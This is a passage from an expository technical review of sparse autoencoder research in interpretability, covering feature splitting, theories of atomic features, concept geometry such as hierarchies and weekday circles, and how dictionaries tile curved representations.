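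Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each of three colours and three shapes its own latent, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

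They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four per direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

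The meta-SAE's parts accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. A model could have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction is partly aligned with "scientist" because that is useful to later layers. The meta-SAE would still find the "scientist" part, and whatever is particular to Einstein would be in the unexplained 45 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that many latents share components, but not that they are only combinations of those components.

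### Giraffes and elephants

Even a stable list of readable latents might not contain the variables the model works with. A thought experiment from an online forum illustrates this possibility with a network that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw from those numbers by geometry alone and use no concept of a giraffe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably still have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one would add "fat giraffe".

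Each animal occupies its own spot in the fifty-dimensional space and appears in few of the requests, so a latent for each gives a sparse description. The fifty numbers are all in use at once, which a sparsity penalty discourages, but someone must know them to understand how the network draws. With suitable values, the network will draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none. The list of animals describes the inputs accurately but is misleading about the computation.

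A reply in the same discussion is that language models, unlike this network, do a great many tasks but only a few at once. Few texts involve the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the syntax of a programming language together. Even if the variables within each task are dense, the tasks themselves are sparse, and a dictionary of limited size does not have room to represent a thousand individual animals for every fifty variables. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a wider dictionary has room for more animals. Neither side offers a measurement that would show how a given latent arose.

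### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that dictionaries split and vary, but argue that this is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They begin with a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here x is a text and f(x) is the vector that represents it. The matrix A has M columns of length 1, the atomic directions. The list z(x) gives the strength of each feature, with no negative entries and at most K that are not zero. They add a condition that keeps different codes from producing the same vector: for some fixed γ > 0, every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries must satisfy

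‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖

The condition uses 2K because two codes with at most K nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2K places. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet this condition when K = 1, with γ about 0.71. They fail it when K = 2, because equal amounts of all three add up to zero.

Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that the features are "rich", meaning that every set of K features occurs together somewhere, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can reconstruct every vector exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input to do so. If a dictionary has M latents and reconstructs every vector with at most K active, it must be A, and its activations must be z, apart from the numbering of the latents.

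Richness rules out the blue-square latent, because a single direction can rebuild "blue" and "square" only in one fixed proportion and so cannot rebuild both a pale blue square and a vivid one. Richness would also rule out the list of animals if furriness, size and the other variables really took on every combination. If users only ask for real animals, richness fails and the theorem does not apply. Ordinary text is clearly not rich either, since every labrador it mentions is also a dog.

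Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is present in a text, and number the features from most to least common. The features beyond the m-th have a total probability of

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

Take a dictionary with m latents, fewer than M, and at most K active at once, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It will contain a close match for every feature with

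pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C that does not depend on m or M. The proof assumes that no feature always accompanies another. In other words, dictionaries of growing size recover a growing run of the most common features. The guarantee is weak. If pᵢ falls off as 1/i², it covers a number of features proportional to the square root of m, which apart from the constant is about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share than the theorem promises.

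### Testing the predictions

If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should recur in all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. General features that vanish when a dictionary grows should also return when it grows further. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison and do not generate text. One model was from Google's Gemini family and the other was based on Llama. The dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 latents.

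In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the other model had a match in every larger dictionary, at the usual threshold of 0.7. When the researchers matched latents by when they fire instead of by direction, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent. This is strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply replace general latents with narrower ones. The evidence mostly concerns common features, though, since the persistent directions, about 3,000 in number, make up little more than 2 per cent of the largest dictionary.

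Dictionaries trained on five different selections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, depending on the pair. Peng and colleagues used principal components, the mutually perpendicular directions along which data vary most, as a baseline. Typically about 1 per cent of these matched, and at most 15 per cent. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they change whenever the mix of text does. Agreement between dictionaries trained on the same text from two random seeds would be a harder baseline. A comparison between the two models further supports the theory, since about 11,000 latents in the largest dictionaries fired on much the same texts.

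To see whether lost general features return, they used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and looked for the latent that best detected each category. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. Some latents in the Gemini dictionaries show the loss and recovery for words beginning with "a". The table gives, for each beginning, the share of words on which the most general "a" latent fired.

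| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the middle row by describing the learned directions as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. If a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", a dictionary with only one latent for them learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all the atoms.

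The dip for "a" disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so the cause seems to be too few active latents more than too small a dictionary. This helps reconcile their optimism with the proof in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, which concerns a sparsity penalty. A penalty always rewards merging "dog" with "labrador", but a fixed k stops doing so once k is large enough. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent and child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. This fits too, although they identified the pairs from correlations and not by the strict test used on GPT-2.

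Choosing k well is hard because nobody knows the true K for a real model. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found no setting that eliminated absorption. With few active latents, the first-letter latents were precise but missed some words they should have fired on, and with many they fired on words they should have ignored. The dictionaries had 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so the theory could still be right about larger ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives reason to doubt that widening alone will help, since under a sparsity penalty splitting continues until each direction in which data occur has its own latent. The recovery principle covers only dictionaries with fewer latents than atoms.

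### What training actually reaches

The recovery principle also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, which low reconstruction error is not enough to establish. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under its approximation, an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any features, even when every feature is a direction. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the approximation treats features as if they appeared one at a time, whereas Peng and colleagues assume that features occur in every combination and that the number of active latents is strictly limited.

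Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. About eight features were present at a time, and some occurred only together with a parent feature. None of the autoencoders recovered the full set, and none merged a parent with its child, as theory predicts an optimal autoencoder would. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but used 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were features present. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure also failed to recover the full set or merge a parent with its child. Doubling the dictionary size helped more than any other change, but it raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

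All of these autoencoders used the original penalty-based design. In the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the fixed-k design that Peng and colleagues favour did far better than its rivals, so Plascencia's result is mainly evidence against treating the older dictionaries as lists of atoms. The evidence for atoms comes from embedding models. Peng and colleagues say the natural next test is on residual streams, the source of most published catalogues.

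If Peng and colleagues are right, some of the geometry in those catalogues comes from the training settings. Two molecules that share an atom point in similar directions, so related latents form a cluster. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is why latents for places in San Francisco lie near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the Claude dictionary of Templeton and colleagues. They predict that such clusters loosen when the autoencoder has enough latents and can activate enough of them at once. Among their own latents for word beginnings in the "a" family, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

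Their theory also leaves some angles open. If feature j, with direction b, occurs only when feature i does, with direction a, then for any λ of zero or more

zᵢ a + zⱼ b = (zᵢ + λzⱼ) a + zⱼ (b − λa)

Both sides give the same vector, and the two latents fire on the same texts, but the child's direction is b on the left and b − λa on the right. For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a dictionary recovers when each feature fires. Two equally correct dictionaries could have different angles between "pet" and "dog".

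## Clusters, hierarchies and circles measured in representation space

The angles in a dictionary are partly arbitrary, so researchers need to check a pattern in them before treating it as a fact about the model. They noticed several such patterns before they had a theory to explain them. Templeton and colleagues mapped the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries with UMAP, a program that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep near neighbours together. Related latents formed neighbourhoods on the map, although in the simplest account of superposition every direction would be as far from the others as possible. The activations also suggest that related latents have similar directions. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and Templeton and colleagues list interference between directions that are not exactly perpendicular as one possible cause.

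A UMAP plot is weak evidence of how latents are arranged, because UMAP distorts distances and someone who can see the labels will find a theme in most clumps. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) went beyond such plots in *The Geometry of Concepts* and measured the arrangement of latents in Gemma 2 2B at three scales.

### Parallelograms and word length

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for relations between individual concepts. A well-known example of such a relation comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the two steps share a direction but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid.

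Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms and trapezoids by computing the difference between every pair of decoder directions and clustering the differences. A tight cluster would mean that many pairs of latents are related in the same way, but they found mostly noise. They then tried the model's activation vectors for known pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals, at an early layer, where many latents each respond to a single token anyway. These vectors did not form good parallelograms or trapezoids either.

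The differences between paired words varied most with word length. In an invented example, going from a country to its capital always adds 2 along one axis, and a second axis records the number of letters. The step from "Austria" to "Vienna" is then (2, −1), and the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" is (2, −7). The angle between these steps is about 47 degrees, but they would be identical without the length axis.

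Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. Each group was one relation, such as country to capital. The clusters became much tighter, and parallelograms and trapezoids appeared.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the method is given the relation each pair belongs to. With 2,304 dimensions to search, it could probably separate even arbitrary groups. Running it on shuffled pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from the method, but Li and colleagues do not describe such a run. The parallelograms also come from the model's activations for chosen words, not from the decoder directions. For the decoder directions, the result is still the noise found in the first search.

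### Latents that fire together

The evidence is better at the middle scale, where Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire on the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents, in blocks of 256 tokens, through a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from layer 12. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block, even on different tokens, so the count mostly reflects shared topics rather than joint firing on one token.

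They turned the counts into a measure of association, and the one that agreed best with the geometry was the phi coefficient. Let a be the number of blocks in which both latents fire, b and c the numbers in which only one or only the other fires, and d the number in which neither does. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If two latents each fire in 10 of 100 blocks and fire together in 6, φ is (6 × 86 − 4 × 4)/900, or about 0.56. If they fire together in one block, the number expected by chance, φ is zero.

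A clustering algorithm then grouped the latents using these values alone, with no information about direction. Li and colleagues call the groups "lobes", after the regions of the brain. When the algorithm made two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When it made three, the prose group split into a group for chat and other dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

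Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the lobes occupy separate regions of the space. They clustered the latents again, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how closely the new clusters matched the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction and tested it on latents left out of its training. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

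These figures clearly show that direction and joint firing are related, but they are a poor measure of how strongly, because with thousands of latents even a modest relation would lie far outside the range of chance. The comparisons also can't show whether the model arranges its features in lobes or the autoencoder created part of the arrangement, since they only rule out directions unrelated to firing. The blending that Peng and colleagues describe could have drawn the code latents together. If it did, the latents in each lobe should be less tightly clustered in wider dictionaries.

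### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and compared it with a cloud drawn from a distribution equally wide in every direction. The variances along the principal components are nearly equal in such a cloud, but for the decoder directions they fall off roughly as a power of their rank, most steeply in the middle of the model. At layer 12 the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth component has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24 the exponents are about −0.25, so it has nearly a third.

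The cloud is therefore long in a few directions and thin in most, and Li and colleagues compare it to a cucumber. They suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. However, the activation vectors show a much gentler decline than the decoder directions, so the autoencoder may cause some of the steepness.

They also used the distances between near neighbours to estimate how clumped the cloud is. Their account of this result is inconsistent, because they define a higher score as more clumping but report lower scores in the middle layers and describe those layers as particularly clumped.

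### Perpendicular offsets in concept hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a prediction of what the angles should be when one concept contains another, as "animal" contains "mammal". None of the measurements above comes with such a prediction. They worked without sparse autoencoders and studied the model's last step, in which the model compares the final activation vector h with a fixed vector for each token, called the token's unembedding vector. The higher the inner product of the two vectors, the more likely the token is to come next.

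Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembedding vectors, which means shifting and stretching the space until the vectors for the whole vocabulary have the same variance in every direction. The opposite change to h keeps the model's predictions the same. Write g(y) for the whitened vector of token y. Adding a vector ℓ to h then changes the log-odds between two tokens by

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Park and colleagues require that a vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. Otherwise it would represent some mixture of "animal" and "dog". By the formula, every animal word must then have the same inner product with ℓ_animal, so "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. They choose the origin so that words for other things have an inner product of zero with ℓ_animal, and they set the length of ℓ_animal so that its inner product with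 each animal word equals its squared length.

Their main result concerns a concept w and a narrower concept z that falls under it. If both have such vectors, then

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

The offset from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. For example, the offset ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals and has no effect on words for anything else, so it represents a choice among animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not affect any such choice, so the two vectors have to be perpendicular.

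In a two-dimensional example, every mammal word is at (1, 0), every bird word is at (0, 1) and all other words are at (0, 0). The vector for "mammal" is (1, 0). The vector for "animal" is (½, ½), which has an inner product of ½ with every animal word and a squared length of ½. The offset from "animal" to "mammal" is (½, −½), which is orthogonal to the animal vector. Adding the animal vector raises the log-odds of both "dog" and "parrot" against "car" by ½ and does not change the odds between "dog" and "parrot".

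Park and colleagues tested the result on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. In Gemma they used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words' inner products with that vector were about as predicted, while those of random words were near zero. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the offset from parent to child was close to zero across the hierarchy, but not when whitening was omitted.

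They also added a vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. The changes for individual mammal-reptile pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a particular pair could easily shift by a factor of three. Because the formula doesn't involve h, the change is the same for every text. The experiment therefore measures the angles again and doesn't provide independent evidence that the model works this way on real sentences.

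### Whether any categories would do

The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argued that the method itself produces the perpendicular offsets. It repeated the analysis on emotions, on categories filled with random objects and on untrained unembedding vectors, and got plots much like those for animals. It attributed this to whitening, which pushes the vectors for different tokens towards right angles, and to the number of dimensions. Two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

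The post shows the problem with a made-up hierarchy. Six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first three are labelled "bleggs", and the first of those is also a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average of the three token vectors, and the vector for "lant" is the first of them. The offset between the two is perpendicular to "blegg", so the theorem holds even though the words mean nothing. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives a dot product of −2 instead of zero, but the definition of length used by Park and colleagues requires the average.)

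In a reply, Park accepted that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and described those added in the second. One replaces the true parent with a random concept, which moves the cosine far from zero. This helps answer the objection about high dimensions, because if child and parent were two random vectors of equal length, nearly at right angles, the cosine between the offset and the parent would be about −0.7. A value near zero requires the child's vector to contain the whole of the parent's. Park also pointed out that the critics had not estimated a vector for "joy". With that vector included, the cosine between "sadness" and its offset from "joy" is 0.68, so the two are not perpendicular.

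The objection that arbitrary categories would produce the same geometry is harder to dismiss. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the offsets from parent to child concepts stayed perpendicular to the parent vectors, because every word on the child's list is also on the parent's list and the two estimates share data. They then estimated each concept from an independent random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained every word in the child's. The cosine for the shuffled offsets moved to around −0.2, while the cosine for the real ones stayed near zero.

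Meaning therefore contributes something, but much less than the original plots suggested. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the same test to vectors built only from a rule for how often words appear near one another, and the offsets were again nearly perpendicular. The pattern is real, but it need not be something the model developed to handle hierarchies.

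The result also applies only to the last layer, because whitening by the unembedding vectors makes sense only there. Most sparse autoencoders work on earlier layers, and Park and colleagues say that the geometry of those layers remains open. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also needs concepts that fit in one token, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. If the result held in earlier layers, it would offer a way to set the angle between "pet" and "dog", which the theory of Peng and colleagues leaves open. A dictionary could have one direction for the parent and a perpendicular one for what the child adds. Park and colleagues recommend something close to this, since the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily and an autoencoder may struggle to separate them.

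### Features that need more than one dimension

In a hierarchy, each concept still has a single vector, but a concept such as the day of the week may not, because its values form a cycle. Two unrelated features also span a plane, so finding the days on a circle in some plane does not establish that the circle is one feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that distinguishes a single two-dimensional feature from two unrelated ones.

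Under one definition, a feature is a function that assigns each relevant input a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the space divides the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. It is also reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the points form a mixture in which b = 0 for a fixed share of them and the others lie elsewhere, as when every breed of dog has its own axis. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

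Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are irreducible. Their coordinates are not independent, because the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and rotating the circle doesn't change this dependence. A straight line also crosses the circle at two points at most, so no line contains a fixed share of the points.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. The scores matter for the days of the week because seven exact points count as a mixture under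 the exact definition, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

Engels and colleagues expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many overlapping latents, so they clustered its decoder directions by cosine similarity to find candidate circles. They then reconstructed activations from each cluster's latents alone and examined the result. Of the 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, one arranged the days of the week in order round a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Autoencoders for Mistral 7B also gave circles for days and months.

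Engels and colleagues had picked out these clusters by eye, so the scores served as a check. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores, though a different way of combining them put months at 105th. Most of the other high-ranking clusters had no clear interpretation, and the researchers say they don't know whether interpretable features of this kind are rare, have more than two dimensions or escaped their method.

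The order of the points is stronger evidence than the scores. Seven labels placed at random round a ring fall into calendar order, in either direction, once in 360 tries, and twelve labels do so once in about 20 million. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, confirmed the order of the days without choosing a plane. They averaged the activation vectors for each day in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and found that the shortest round trip through the seven averages in the full space always followed the calendar.

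### Moving a day round the circle

A circle could exist without affecting what the model writes. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a day and a number from one to seven, and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle is not sufficient for doing the arithmetic.

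In the two larger models, they changed the activation vector on the token for the starting day or month. They took the first five principal components of these vectors and fitted a linear probe that reads off a position on a circle. For the day numbered α, the target position was

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then replaced, for example, the position for "Monday" on the circle with the one for "Thursday", and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. If the circle encodes the day of the week, the model should now answer as if the prompt had said Thursday.

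In the early layers, moving the point along the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a real Thursday prompt, and usually better than replacing all five principal components. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. When Engels and colleagues moved the point off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

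The plane from the sparse autoencoder did nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the model's score for the new answer exceeded its score for the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the prompts. When the researchers used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane gave no lead. Because the autoencoder was not trained on the task, this is good evidence that the plane is part of the model's representations rather than an artefact of fitting the probe.

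The experiment shows that later layers can get the day mentioned in the prompt from the circle. It doesn't show that the model finds the answer by turning a point round the circle, since any method of adding two to Thursday would give the same result. According to the title of a 2026 study cited by Gupta and colleagues, Llama uses base-10 addition for such problems. Setting the rest of the vector to its average also removes any other copy of the day, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough, but not that the model normally depends on it alone.

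### The space between the days

If the circle of days were a continuous scale, points between two days would represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but doubt that it represents time. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", for which the model has to predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction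 by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words gave to all the days alike. They did this by swapping the weekday in each excerpt for the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. That shift accounted for most of the wide scatter in the original activations.

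They also moved the activation steadily round the ring at layer 2. The output changed in seven steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days. At layer 28, near the output, the same movement had a smoother effect, which may explain why an earlier study that intervened there saw continuous change.

The weekdays are thus best described as seven states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps in the output come from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, but the results on time, uncertainty and web text don't depend on those scores. Days are an unfavourable case for continuity, since people don't need a name for anything between Monday and Tuesday. Colours or temperatures may well behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work. The weekday circle qualifies as irreducible only by its graded scores,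 because seven tight clusters are close to being seven exact points, which the strict definition counts as a mixture.

### What "linear" means

Engels and colleagues originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in July 2024 that a feature with several dimensions can still be linear. He took linearity to mean only that features add together and that a stronger feature has a longer vector, and neither property requires a feature to lie along a single direction.

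Engels and colleagues agreed, and the published title has the words "One-Dimensionally" in it. Their own version of the superposition hypothesis keeps the addition:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each fᵢ is a short list of coordinates, such as a position on the weekday circle, and the matrix Vᵢ turns it into a vector in the model's space. The subspaces for different features are nearly perpendicular. If every fᵢ is a single number, the formula becomes the ordinary sum of directions. The circles in GPT-2 also fit Olah's condition on strength, because their radius varies with the strength of the feature. The points therefore form a cone, in which the angle gives the day and the distance from the tip gives the strength.

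The two sides therefore disagree more about the meaning of "linear" than about the evidence, but the choice of meaning affects what the hypothesis rules out. The circles are counterexamples if "linear" means one direction per feature, but not if it means only that features add and scale. This looser meaning allows almost any shape inside a feature's subspace, so the hypothesis does not predict which shapes to expect. It also gives less support to sparse autoencoders as they are normally used, because a catalogue that lists one-directional latents separately will split up any feature that needs two dimensions.

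The regularities measured so far do not follow from one another. The result on hierarchies relates "Tuesday" to "weekday", but it would still hold if the days lay round the circle in alphabetical order. The definition of an irreducible feature allows circles but does not predict them, and it does not explain why latents for code lie near latents for mathematics. The findings also concern different vectors. The lobes were measured in decoder directions from the middle of a model, the hierarchies in whitened unembedding vectors, and the circles in activations on particular words. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structures they measured form. The most developed candidate for a common cause is the statistics of which words occur together, which Nava and Wyart tested as an explanation for hierarchies.

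## How a sparse autoencoder divides a curved representation among many latents

A sparse autoencoder tends to use different latents for different parts of the circle of weekdays. It could describe all seven days with a handful of shared latents, because the circle lies in a plane and two numbers specify any point in a plane. The circle is an example of a representation manifold, a low-dimensional curve or surface on which the activations for one concept lie. How an autoencoder divides a manifold depends on the training objective as well as the model, so labels for the separate pieces can be accurate even if they don't describe the whole manifold.

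### Why extra latents lower the loss on a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle of radius 1. The decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent fired on one arc of it. Researchers call it tiling when many latents cover a shape and each responds to a small part of it. Autoencoders with more latents had a slightly lower loss, which levelled off only once there were dozens of latents.

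The gain comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose four latents point along the axes, to the right, up, left and down. The point (1, 0) needs one latent with the value 1. The point (0.71, 0.71), halfway between two latents, needs both at 0.71, which makes a total of 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at it would rebuild it with a total of 1, the lowest possible for a point at distance 1. It therefore pays to have a latent close to every point. If n latents are evenly spaced and a code rebuilds each point exactly from its two nearest latents, the average total is

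tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. On a circle, the benefit of adding more latents shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. They considered a feature that fills a sphere in its own subspace and a dictionary that already has one direction for each perpendicular axis. Adding any other direction within the subspace still lowers the penalised loss, as long as the penalty is not too strong and the codes are optimal. This happens because the penalty shrinks the codes. In their version of the loss, which halves the reconstruction error, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers each value by 0.1. The point (0.71, 0.71) then gets the code (0.61, 0.61), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). A new latent along the diagonal has an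 inner product of 0.14 with that error, so activating it slightly lowers the reconstruction term at a rate of 0.14 per unit of activation and raises the penalty by only 0.1 per unit. They also showed that a dictionary with exact duplicates of the axis directions is unstable, because even a tiny rotation of a duplicate lowers the loss, so the loss favours spreading spare latents out.

Their proof does not cover autoencoders that fix the number of active latents, k. For these, they have a counting argument that applies when the latents available to a feature at any one point are fewer than its dimensions. If the feature has d dimensions and radius r, and the largest permitted error is ε, the number of latents must be at least a constant times

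(r/ε)^((d − k)/k)

When only one latent is active at a time, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of latents needed for a circle and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional feature. Once the number of latents active at a time (k) reaches the feature's dimension (d), d directions are enough however small the permitted error, provided activations can be negative.

The change can be abrupt, as an experiment on artificial data shows. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that made up 90 per cent of a fixed-k autoencoder's contribution to a known subspace. With 64 latents active in total, a 16-dimensional feature took about 32 latents, or two per dimension. This is the expected number, because latents cannot be negative and each axis therefore needs one for each direction. With 32 active, the same feature took about 647 latents, and the reconstruction got worse. Four-dimensional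 features took about eight latents in both cases.

### Common manifolds against rare features

A latent that refines a circle is not available for a concept that the dictionary still lacks. To work out how an autoencoder should divide its latents, Michaud and colleagues borrowed a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a network of limited size spreads its capacity over clusters of data. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second, as they acknowledge, but together the two let the expected loss split into one term per feature:

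p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of activation vectors in which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, L(n) stops falling after the first latent. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features, which is consistent with the Claude dictionaries, where more common features were more likely to be covered.

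Now suppose that every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls gradually, as n^−β, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, because otherwise moving a latent would help. The gain on feature i is about β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

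Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so nᵢ is about (D/i)^γ, and the whole dictionary has

N ≈ D^γ (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

Everything depends on whether γ is above or below 1. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a fixed number however large D becomes. N therefore grows as D^γ, which means that

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

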